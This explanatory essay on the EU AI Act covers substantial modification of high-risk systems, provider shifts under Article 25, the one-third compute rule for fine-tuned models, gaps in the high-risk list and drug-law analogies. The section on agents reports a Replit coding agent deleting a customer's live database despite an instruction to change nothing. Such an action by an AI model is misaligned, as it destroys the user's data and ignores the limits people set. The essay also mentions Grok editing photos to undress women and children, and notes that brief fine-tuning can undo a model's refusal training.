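Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and education, the provider does this itself. Under *Recital 128*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. This applies even if nobody sells the modified version on and the existing customer keeps using it.

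The Act's definition covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Under that wording, a provider that moved a CV-sorting tool to another operating system might need a new assessment even if the tool ranked every applicant as before. The definition, which is binding, requires an actual effect, but a provider usually has to test the new version to find out whether there is one.

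A new assessment doesn't have to start from scratch. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) draws on the EU's general guide to product rules. Under that guide, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect, and it can treat a software update as maintenance if the product's compliance stays the same. The paper is part of a CERRE series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

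Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The human resources department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated all this, it is likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to judge:

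- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

Even retraining, which sounds like the most harmless of these changes, can have effects that an average hides. Suppose 800 applicants come from a majority group and 200 from a minority, and the old version assesses 90% of each group correctly. The retrained version assesses 92% of the majority and 82% of the minority correctly. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, since 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 82 = 90, but mistakes about minority applicants have risen from 20 to 36. A provider that checked only overall accuracy would miss the change.

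Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU authorities have done for medical software. He also warns that a strict reading could discourage companies from improving their systems, which is a fair concern because some release updates every week. But a lenient reading lets small changes add up. Twelve monthly updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points would take a system from 90% to 86.4%, even though no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification.

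Companies also test new versions on real customers, often by giving a randomly chosen share of them the updated system and comparing the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems this way, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. It is unclear whether a trial inside a service already on sale is a test of a future product or the release of a modified one. If it is a release, the provider may need to complete the new assessment before it can run the trial and learn what the update does.

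Most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason not to update them. A provider that redesigned such a system to fix a serious weakness could bring it under the full set of duties.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning its updates. Article 43(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

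The paragraph fits a system that adjusts itself as it processes new cases, but it fits less well when engineers retrain a system every three months and release the result as a new version. If those updates are planned, they can probably still avoid counting as substantial modifications, because only an unplanned change can count as one, whether or not the system learns by itself.

The freedom this gives a provider depends on how specific the plan must be. "We will retrain the system to improve its performance" would cover almost any change. A more useful plan for the hiring system might allow retraining every three months on the same kind of data, require each new version to be tested on a fixed set of past applications, and permit release only if accuracy stayed above 88% for every group. The retrained version described above would fail that test because it assesses only 82% of minority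 applicants correctly.

Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment costs more but leaves fewer updates to reassess later. However, a provider can foresee only some of the changes it will make. For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. A provider could therefore write a generous plan and approve it itself, though a national authority might later disagree.

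### When another company becomes the provider

If someone other than the original provider makes the change, the question is also who must do the new assessment. The European Commission's text of Article 25 lists three cases in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
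2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A supermarket that sold another firm's hiring chatbot under its own brand would fall under the branding rule even if it changed nothing else. The two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract, but the Act does not give that option to a company that modifies a system or gives it a new purpose. The retailer in Schnurr's example would therefore become the provider of its reconfigured system, and would have to assess how well the system evaluates employees for promotion.

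One paragraph exempts the original vendor from the duty to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Schnurr notes that a separate paragraph, on written agreements with suppliers, contains no similar exception. A vendor that has banned high-risk uses might therefore still have to help under the second paragraph.

The Act also doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor could keep sending updates to a retailer without knowing that the retailer had become the provider of its copy. Each update might then be an unplanned change to a system that the retailer had already assessed. A contract can deal with this by requiring each company to notify the other of changes, but only if the companies anticipate the problem.

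artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. In its May 2026 draft on high-risk systems, the Commission listed the same three cases without examples and said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Those guidelines still appear to be unpublished in early December 2026. Providers of Annex III systems have a year left before their duties begin, so late guidance would leave them little time to rewrite contracts.

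### New uses that nobody decides on

The Article 25 rule on new purposes works best when a company makes a clear decision, such as building a recruiting tool that sends CVs to a general chat assistant and returns a ranked list.

Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives the same assistant to all its employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs but still rank the applicants themselves. Later, some of them ask it to compare the applicants' skills, experience and degrees. By then the assistant is close to doing the ranking, though no manager has decided to use it for that, and its purpose may not have changed on any particular day.

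An assistant that was never high-risk has no conformity assessment, so a new use can only be compared with its intended purpose, which depends on how the provider presented it. If any slight contribution to hiring were enough to make a company the provider of a high-risk system, a very large number of ordinary companies would qualify. But a company could avoid the duties by not asking what its staff were doing if the rule covered only formal decisions to use the assistant in hiring.

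Assistants that act on their own make this harder. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent with access to the company's files and email to "sort out the vacancy in accounts". The agent might look up the job description, compare the applicants and invite three of them to an interview. Neither the manager nor the provider chose to use the agent to rank people. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody modifies a system's purpose, so it is unclear how it applies when the system reaches a high-risk use while carrying out a broader instruction.

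The Act requires certain deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system under Annex III, and Uuk reports that they must update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026. But the duty applies only once a system is high-risk, so it doesn't help a company notice that its staff have gradually turned a writing assistant into a hiring tool.

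### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 deals with systems, but a company can also modify the general-purpose model underneath, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act doesn't settle who is then responsible for the model, or what kind of modification creates a new one. The Commission tried to fill both gaps in guidelines it published in July 2025.

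The general principle is that a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original model. (A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead.)

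A common approximation for training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- original training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- one third of that: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A group of hospitals fine-tunes the whole model on 500 million tokens of medical records. This takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.005% of the original training compute. To cross the rule's threshold, the hospitals would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the result here depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer.

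Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes near that amount, so the rule keeps thousands of small companies from becoming model providers by accident. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that does cross the threshold has duties only for its modification. It might, for example, add details of its new data and methods to the original provider's documentation.

However, compute is a poor measure of a modification's effects. A short fine-tuning run can undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. This could matter far more than a long run that teaches the model Finnish grammar. The principle about significant changes in systemic risk might still cover the short run, but a company that looks only at the one-third figure would conclude it had no duties.

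Successive modifications are also a problem. If three companies adapt the model in turn and each uses 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each adds 30% of the original compute and stays below the threshold. Together they add 90%, so the last model could differ greatly from the first without any of the three companies becoming its provider.

The one-third rule doesn't exempt a modifier from the separate rules on systems. Deciding which emergency patients to treat first is another use listed in Annex III. If the hospitals built their fine-tuned model into a program that did this, they could be providers of a high-risk system, even though they added only 0.005% to the model's training.

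### When an updated system is still the same one

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act raises the question of when two AI systems, or two versions of one system, count as the same, and answers it only in part. The rule on substantial modification sets out when an updated system becomes a new one, but it gives no method for combining changes in accuracy, fairness and safety into a single judgement. The Act also has no test for whether two Annex III systems on sale at the same time are the same.

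Ferrario's test describes a system by three things. Its function (F) is what its designers built it to do. Its trustworthiness profile (P) is the set of documented commitments that define working properly, such as being accurate, treating groups fairly and giving explanations. Its trustworthiness level (L) summarises how well it is meeting those commitments at a given time. A system at time t₁ is the same system at t₂ if, and only if:

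F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂)

He applies this to a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, so the patients arriving no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the program overnight for about a month and adds constraints meant to reduce unfairness between age groups. It also adds explanations of how a patient would have had to differ to get high priority, for example by being ten years older and having a lower illness-severity score. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't directly oversee.

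Doctors then notice that the explanations have become circular and useless in conversations with families. The provider insists that the program is the same because its accuracy has stayed stable. Many doctors think it needs a full reassessment, and some no longer trust it. Eleven other institutions have licences for the same product.

By Ferrario's test, the program has probably become a new system. The fairness constraints and the explanations change its profile, unless the provider committed to those changes in advance. He adds that the retraining probably reflects a fall in the trustworthiness level and refers to a drop in accuracy, but in his description of the case accuracy remained stable. The result doesn't depend on a drop in accuracy, since a changed profile is enough to make the system new.

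The test is less convincing for the hiring system that the retailer retrains every year. Its function and profile stay the same, so whether it counts as a new system depends only on its level. If the level is an exact number, nearly every retraining would count as producing a new system under the test, even if it only raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.1%.

Ferrario avoids this by dividing the level into a few plateaus, such as high, medium and low. Movements within a plateau don't matter, but the provider should consider a new assessment when the system crosses a boundary. With a boundary at 88%, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% would leave the system the same, so routine retraining would usually not create a new system. Plateaus also deal well with the twelve small updates, because the test compares accuracy with a fixed boundary and not with last month's version. The system would lose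 its "high" status as soon as its accuracy fell below 88%.

But cut-offs separate the plateaus, so a fall from 88.1% to 87.9% could require a new assessment while a fall from 95% to 88.1% would not. Read literally, the test also makes a system new when it improves enough to reach a higher plateau, although Ferrario mainly discusses reassessment after a decline.

Combining several qualities into one level is a more serious weakness. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary fall in one quality if the others stayed high. Suppose the level is the average of accuracy and fairness scores, both 0.90. If retraining raises accuracy to 0.96 and lowers fairness to 0.84, the average is still 0.90 and the system counts as the same system, though some applicants are now worse off. The Act requires a provider to meet each requirement separately. Ferrario accepts that the weights will depend on the designer and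 the setting, and wants providers to declare and justify them. A minimum score for each quality would be a simpler safeguard.

His question about systems on sale at the same time may be more useful in practice. If inspectors find that the triage program makes dangerous mistakes in one hospital, they need to know whether the other eleven institutions have the same problem. They can't tell from the product name, because one hospital's engineers have altered their copy. A record of each copy's purpose, commitments, measured performance and version would help, even if nobody accepted the rest of his theory.

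### US medical devices and UN vehicle rules

In the United States, the FDA has a more developed way to plan for changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to add an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA accepts it, later changes that follow the plan don't need another review.

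In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an intensive-care patient is getting worse. Its plan allows retraining that reduces false alarms, as long as the software still detects at least 95% of real emergencies in a specified test. A new version that cuts false alarms by a third and detects 96% can go straight to hospitals. A version that detects only 94% can't, and neither can one that predicts heart attacks a day in advance, because the plan doesn't cover that function.

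The main difference from the AI Act is that the FDA examines the plan before the company can rely on it, so the FDA is unlikely to accept a vague promise to improve performance. But the company must wait for the FDA and know in some detail what it will want to change. This approach suits a device with one job and measurable results better than a general assistant whose provider can't list its uses.

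UN Regulation 156, which governments agreed in 2020, covers software updates to cars and other vehicles. In countries that apply it, including EU members, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must also run a certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, it must work out whether the update affects anything the approval covered, such as the brakes. If so, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

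The manufacturer also records which software versions each vehicle has, and assigns an identification number to the software relevant to a particular approval. An inspector can use this number to check whether a car on the road has approved software. The inspectors in the triage case lacked a similar check. If a wireless update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state.

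Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to consider the effect of every update, including those they might otherwise have treated as trivial. This works partly because vehicle approvals already divide a car into functions with technical requirements. A provider of a hiring system could number its versions just as easily, but would have more trouble saying which of the Act's requirements a new version affected, particularly while most of the technical standards are unfinished.

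### When behaviour changes and the software doesn't

All these rules depend on somebody making a change, but a system can also become more dangerous while its software stays the same. The triage program was already assessing patients unlike those in its training data before the provider retrained it, so it may have made more mistakes in the first week of the outbreak than after any of the updates.

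Connected systems can have this problem even when every company follows the rules. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that estimate to set alarm limits on the ward afterwards. The first provider updates its program to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as its plan allows. Suppose the old version put an 80-year-old's risk at 22% and the new one puts it at 17%. If the ward program uses tight alarm limits only for patients above 20%, it will now monitor this patient less closely. Nobody has altered the ward program, but its provider tested it with the old estimates, so it may miss warning signs it would have caught before.

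| Rule or test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification in the AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | A series of small changes; new surroundings; effects on connected systems |
| Article 25 | Rebranding, modification or a new purpose chosen by another company | New uses that develop gradually among staff |
| One-third rule | Very large additions to a model's training | Small amounts of training with large effects |
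| Ferrario's test with plateaus | A large enough fall in overall performance, whatever the cause | Harm to one group that gains elsewhere offset |
| US change control plans | Changes outside the plan that the FDA accepted | New kinds of patient; effects on connected systems |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates that affect a vehicle's approval | Unchanged software that works badly on altered roads |

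Ferrario's test is the only one in the table that the outbreak itself could trigger, because it measures how well the system works, not what anyone did to it. Under this test, a program could become a "new" system overnight without any change to its code. Although that result is strange, a regulator would have some reason to accept it, because the evidence from the old assessment would no longer show that the program was safe.

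The AI Act deals with such cases through monitoring instead. A high-risk provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and check that it still meets the requirements. If it doesn't, the provider must correct it, even if nobody has modified it. US medical device law and vehicle law impose separate duties to report or correct dangerous products, so someone may still have to act where the update rules leave a gap.

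Monitoring is probably the better tool here, because the hospital needs a triage program that works more than it needs a ruling on whether the program counts as new. But monitoring depends on data that the provider often doesn't have. A hospital may learn weeks later that the program gave a patient too low a priority, and a retailer will hardly ever learn that an applicant it rejected would have done the job well. The duty to monitor also covers only high-risk systems. If a general assistant has gradually come to be used for ranking job applicants and nobody has noticed the change, its provider has no duty under these rules to check how well it ranks them.

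## Systems that fit no listed class

An office assistant that gradually comes to be used for ranking job applicants has a use on the EU's high-risk list, but many systems that can hurt people never do. The list, Annex III, covers particular uses within eight broad areas, so a use can be missing either because it isn't listed within its area or because it falls outside all eight. Software that prices car insurance arguably falls within a listed area, access to essential services, but the only insurance uses on the list are life and health. A chatbot that plays a girlfriend doesn't obviously fall within any of the eight areas.

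Neither system's provider has any of the high-risk duties unless another use of the system triggers them. Other laws still apply. The Act's recitals name the EU's general product safety rules as a safety net for products whose AI is not high-risk. New product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let people claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. But neither set of rules would make an insurer check whether its software overcharged drivers with foreign surnames. Discrimination law forbids such overcharging, but a driver has to find out about it before bringing a claim.

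### Who can add to the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the system must be intended for use in one of Annex III's eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the systems already listed. The Commission could therefore add car insurance if it had evidence of such a risk. It can't add a ninth area, because that requires an ordinary law.

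The condition about risk is hard to apply because the list includes both lie detectors for asylum seekers and software that detects cheating in exams, and it isn't obvious whose risk a new system has to match. The Commission gave a clear reason in one case. It decided that cameras that detect traffic offences pose less risk than the police systems on the list, mainly because the penalties are administrative rather than criminal.

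The Act's review clause, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the high-risk list in Annex III or the list of prohibited practices. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas.

The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026 and proposed no change to Annex III. The Commission had consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and sorted 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. Around 20% of respondents wanted additions to the high-risk list. Their suggestions included tenant screening, debt collection and more kinds of insurance.

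Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act or already covered by other EU law. About 30%, or some 1,140, seemed worth a closer look, and a third of those, about 380, probably belonged to one of the eight areas. Many of the 380 matched a listed use, such as scanning CVs. But the Commission also found "a considerable number" that fell in a listed area without clearly matching any listed use, many of them political disinformation campaigns. It marked these for monitoring.

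This is a reasonable first pass, but the OECD database draws mostly on media reports, so it overrepresents harms that make the news. Newspapers report a deepfake of a politician, but probably not a program's unexplained rejection of a tenant. The Commission acknowledged that the database was incomplete, yet it partly relied on the absence of incidents when it decided that self-study software wasn't risky enough to list.

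Many member states thought it premature to amend the list before the high-risk rules started to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027, so on this view the evidence for a first amendment would only begin to emerge in 2028. Even then, most of it would concern systems already on the list, because only their providers have to monitor performance.

It also isn't certain that the Commission could have used its power yet. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 7 as applying from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because it is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed. The Commission says its review powers operate before the high-risk rules apply, but it hasn't tested that by adding anything.

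The legislature has amended the Act once. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the July amendment the first formal set of changes to the Act. The amendment added a prohibition but did not change Article 7, and its recitals discuss no new high-risk use.

### Apps that make fake nude images

In June 2019 the news site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies spread. In 2020 researchers found a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In September 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo shared fake nudes of local schoolgirls, some as young as 11.

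The EU's ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026, almost seven and a half years after the report on DeepNude. The delay was only partly due to slow reaction to a new technology. The harm was already well known when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but the Act dealt with deepfakes by requiring a label. A label does little for a schoolgirl whose classmates share a picture they already know is fake.

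The existing prohibitions did not help either. They cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the European Commission concluded in its review that a nude-image app does neither to its victim, who may never have used it. A 2024 directive on violence against women makes it a crime to create and publish such images, but countries have until June 2027 to adopt it, and it punishes the person who shares the picture rather than the company that sells the tool.

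Once legislators took the problem up, they moved quickly. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify the high-risk rules. Two months later, the public was angry at Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for editing photos to undress women and children at users' request. The Parliament and the Council added a ban to the bill, and the ban applied about a year after the original proposal. They could move this quickly because an amending law happened to be under negotiation. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to propose a separate law.

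Some governments thought the process was too hasty. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Finland argued that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and delay the rest of the package, and that companies needed good notice. Ireland supported the ban. Companies had 131 days between the law's publication and the date it applied.

The wording makes fairly clear what is forbidden. The European Union limited the part on adults to realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or the brightening of an existing nude photo. The part on child abuse material permits police work and safety testing where national law allows it.

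The safeguards are less definite. An image generator sold for ordinary purposes needs "reasonable and adequate" protection against producing this material, a standard that depends partly on the state of the art, according to the recitals. A provider knows which pictures it has to prevent but can't know exactly how many attempts its filters must stop. A fixed list of filters, however, would soon be out of date.

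### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend, partner or confidant. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with one. The AI Act was still being negotiated at the time, but its final list of high-risk uses doesn't include companion chatbots.

Several EU duties still reach them:

- The provider must make clear that the user is talking to a machine.
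- The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability.
- A chatbot that recognises emotions is high-risk. The definition requires biometric data, so it can cover a companion that listens for sadness in a user's voice but not one that infers it from typed words alone.
- A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is likely to be a medical device.
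- Data-protection law applies. Italy's regulator ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, and later fined its developer €5 million.

The European Commission covered most of these in its review, after one member state asked whether self-help chatbots should be high-risk. It found that most such chatbots match no listed use and decided to gather more evidence. An unlisted product has more duties than one might expect, but a text-based chatbot that makes no medical claims and isn't designed to manipulate anyone has no specific duty under the AI Act to respond sensibly when a user mentions suicide.

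Consumer law may fill part of this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of 11 November that would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty digital duties. The proposal responds to concerns including manipulative and addictive design. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the proposal can't help anyone soon.

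American states wrote new classes instead:

| State | In force | What the law covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots that a reasonable user would believe can provide therapy | Disclose that it is AI; don't sell what users confide |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy delivered by AI | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| New York | November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
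| California | January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Publish and follow a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks; keep sexual images from them |

California enacted SB 243 about a year after a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

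The states chose different tests for similar products. New York's test depends on what the system was designed to do, Utah's largely on what users would reasonably think, and California's on what the system is capable of. California's test is the broadest. A general assistant that remembers its users and talks warmly with them about personal matters such as divorce can probably meet social needs, even if its provider markets it for spreadsheet work. To narrow the class, legislators exempted bots used only for customer service or technical help, along with certain video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A provider can't use the customer-service exemption for an assistant that also engages in social conversation.

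A capability test avoids the dispute over intended purpose that paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines has caused in Europe. California can define the class broadly because the duties are light. If companion status had required a full conformity assessment, providers would have fought much harder over which systems it covered. It is unknown whether the duties work. Operators make their first reports to the state's suicide-prevention office in July 2027, and those will give the number of referrals to crisis services, not the number of people helped.

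### Agents that act in many areas

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are hard to classify because one agent can work in several of the eight listed areas in an afternoon and still cause its most serious harm outside all of them.

The European Commission's draft guidelines have no separate class for agents. Their rule against splitting one high-risk system into exempt parts covers agents that work together, but only if someone intended the high-risk purpose. An agent that starts ranking applicants by itself after a loose instruction may fall outside the rule. If the provider advertises the agent for everything, paragraph 12 would probably make it high-risk anyway.

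Whether a use is listed also depends on whom the agent acts for. Ranking applicants for an employer is a listed use, but writing and submitting 300 applications for a job seeker is not, although the agent could misstate her qualifications in every one.

AI systems can also cause damage unrelated to any listed use. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Software development is not one of the eight listed areas. If the agent had also screened CVs, the high-risk duties would have applied to it, but they would have been aimed mainly at unfair hiring.

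Adding "agents" to Annex III would be an odd fit because the annex lists systems by purpose, and acting without supervision is a way of operating. A narrow duty, such as logging actions or asking a person before deleting anything, would suit the danger better. US regulators did something similar when they imposed an emergency-call duty on internet telephony without first classifying it. The AI Act contains no such duty for agents outside the high-risk class.

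### Drugs that differ slightly from banned ones

Drug law has had this problem for longer, and some drug makers deliberately look for gaps in it. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 regulates drugs by listing them. A chemist who changes one part of a banned molecule may get an unlisted drug with similar effects, and can sell it until officials list it too. Since 1984 the US government has been able to list a substance temporarily after giving 30 days' notice, at present for two years with a possible third. This is much faster than ordinary listing, but each temporary listing still covers only one substance or one defined group.

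In 1986 Congress added a rule for analogues. It treats a substance intended for human consumption like a drug on the strictest list if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and it has, or its seller claims it has, a substantially similar or stronger effect. (Most courts require both, though the text can be read as requiring only one.) The substance doesn't have to be listed first, so the rule covers a new drug from the day someone invents it.

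The federal analogue law gives people poor notice of what it bans. Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held the law too vague to apply to a drug called AET. Each jury also decides similarity for itself, so the same powder can be an analogue in one trial and legal in another. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the unfairness by requiring prosecutors to prove that the seller knew either that the substance was controlled or that it had the features that made it an analogue. This protects people who made honest mistakes, but it makes cases harder to prove.

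In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration took another route for fentanyl, temporarily banning every unlisted substance that differs from it by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. A chemist can check whether a molecule is banned before making it by comparing it with the five descriptions, and prosecutors don't have to prove what it does to the brain. But the class can include substances with no opioid effect, which scientists then need special permission to study.

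The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that law-enforcement encounters with these substances had fallen by nearly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. This is good evidence that the ban discouraged variants, though China, a major source, also banned the whole class in 2019. Even so, deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022. Dealers also began selling nitazenes, a family of opioids with a different structure, which the five descriptions don't cover.

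The United Kingdom went furthest with its Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, which bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt, and drugs already listed under the older law remain covered by it. Simple possession is an offence only in prison.

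The wording covered almost any new chemical, but people still argued about whether it covered some old ones. The government's scientific advisers thought that poppers, inhaled chemicals that relax blood vessels, fell outside the definition because they didn't act directly on the brain. In 2017 two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after evidence that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument for gas sold at festivals. In 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the traditional list, mainly so that police could act against possession.

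The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and that the share of adults in England and Wales who had used one in the past year had fallen from 0.7% to 0.4%. But street dealers had taken over part of the trade, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The ban ended open sale, which it was best placed to do. Its effect on harm is much less clear, partly because ministers also added many synthetic cannabinoids to the older list in the same year as the ban.

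### Gene-edited plants

A 2001 EU directive on genetically modified organisms starts with a broad definition, covering any organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally, and then exempts some methods. One exempt method is mutagenesis, which includes irradiating seeds and keeping the useful mutants, as breeders had done for decades.

Gene editing arrived later and can change a chosen stretch of DNA without leaving foreign genes behind. It causes mutations, so French farming groups and the French government disagreed about whether the exemption covered it. On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the same authorisation as plants carrying a gene from another species.

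The broad class automatically covered the new method, so there was no gap in the law, but the rules fit the method badly. A plant with one deliberate change needed years of assessment, while an irradiated plant with thousands of random changes needed none. Defenders of the ruling could reply that a new method deserves caution until people have experience with it. That is a fair reason for checks, but a weak reason to keep the same checks indefinitely. The ruling was also hard to enforce, because a laboratory often can't tell whether a small change came from editing or from nature.

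In July 2023 the Commission proposed two new classes. Plants with changes that could also have come from conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the GM rules, and others would stay under a modified version of them. The proposal limited the first class to plants with at most 20 changes, and the French food-safety agency criticised the scientific basis for that limit. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, which keeps plants edited to tolerate herbicides out of the lighter class. In December 2026 growers are still working under the 2018 ruling. The new rules have a two-year transition after they enter into force, so they can't apply before 2028, when the misfit will have lasted about ten years.

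### Speed and clear notice

When a law lists what it covers, people know exactly what is regulated, but the law doesn't apply to anything else until someone amends the list. A broad ban applies to new systems immediately, though people may be unsure whether borderline cases fall under it. That uncertainty matters in AI law even though few providers risk prison, because fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice.

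Copying the analogue rule would make any system high-risk if it poses a risk "equivalent" to that of a listed one. Article 7 already contains that test, but the Commission applies it and announces the result before any duty begins. The test would work much worse if each provider had to apply it alone, because a small company with a tenant-screening tool would need to guess how an authority would later compare its tool with credit scoring.

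The fentanyl approach looks more promising for gaps inside the eight areas. The EU could list software that scores individuals to decide whether, or at what price, they get an essential service, instead of adding tenant screening, car insurance and debt collection one by one. Providers could check for themselves whether their software fits that description. The class would include some harmless programs, as the fentanyl class does, though the existing exemptions would release a few of them. It would not cover companions or coding agents, just as the ban on fentanyl's relatives did not cover the nitazenes.

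For systems that fit no listed class, temporary listing is the best of the drug-law tools. After a short notice period, the Commission could impose a few duties on a new kind of system for two years, and the duties would lapse unless legislators confirmed them. This would require a new law, since Article 7 allows no additions outside the eight areas. Finland's objection would apply with some force, because no provider can build a quality-management system in 30 days. A temporary listing could therefore require only things a company can do quickly, such as reporting serious incidents or sending a suicidal user to a crisis line.

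## Numerical cut-offs for general-purpose and frontier models

A list of uses can't define a general-purpose model, however quickly officials update it, because a model counts as general-purpose by how many different things it can do. Models range from programs that only transcribe speech to large chatbots, with many in between, but a legal duty either applies to a model or doesn't. Legislators have dealt with this mainly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

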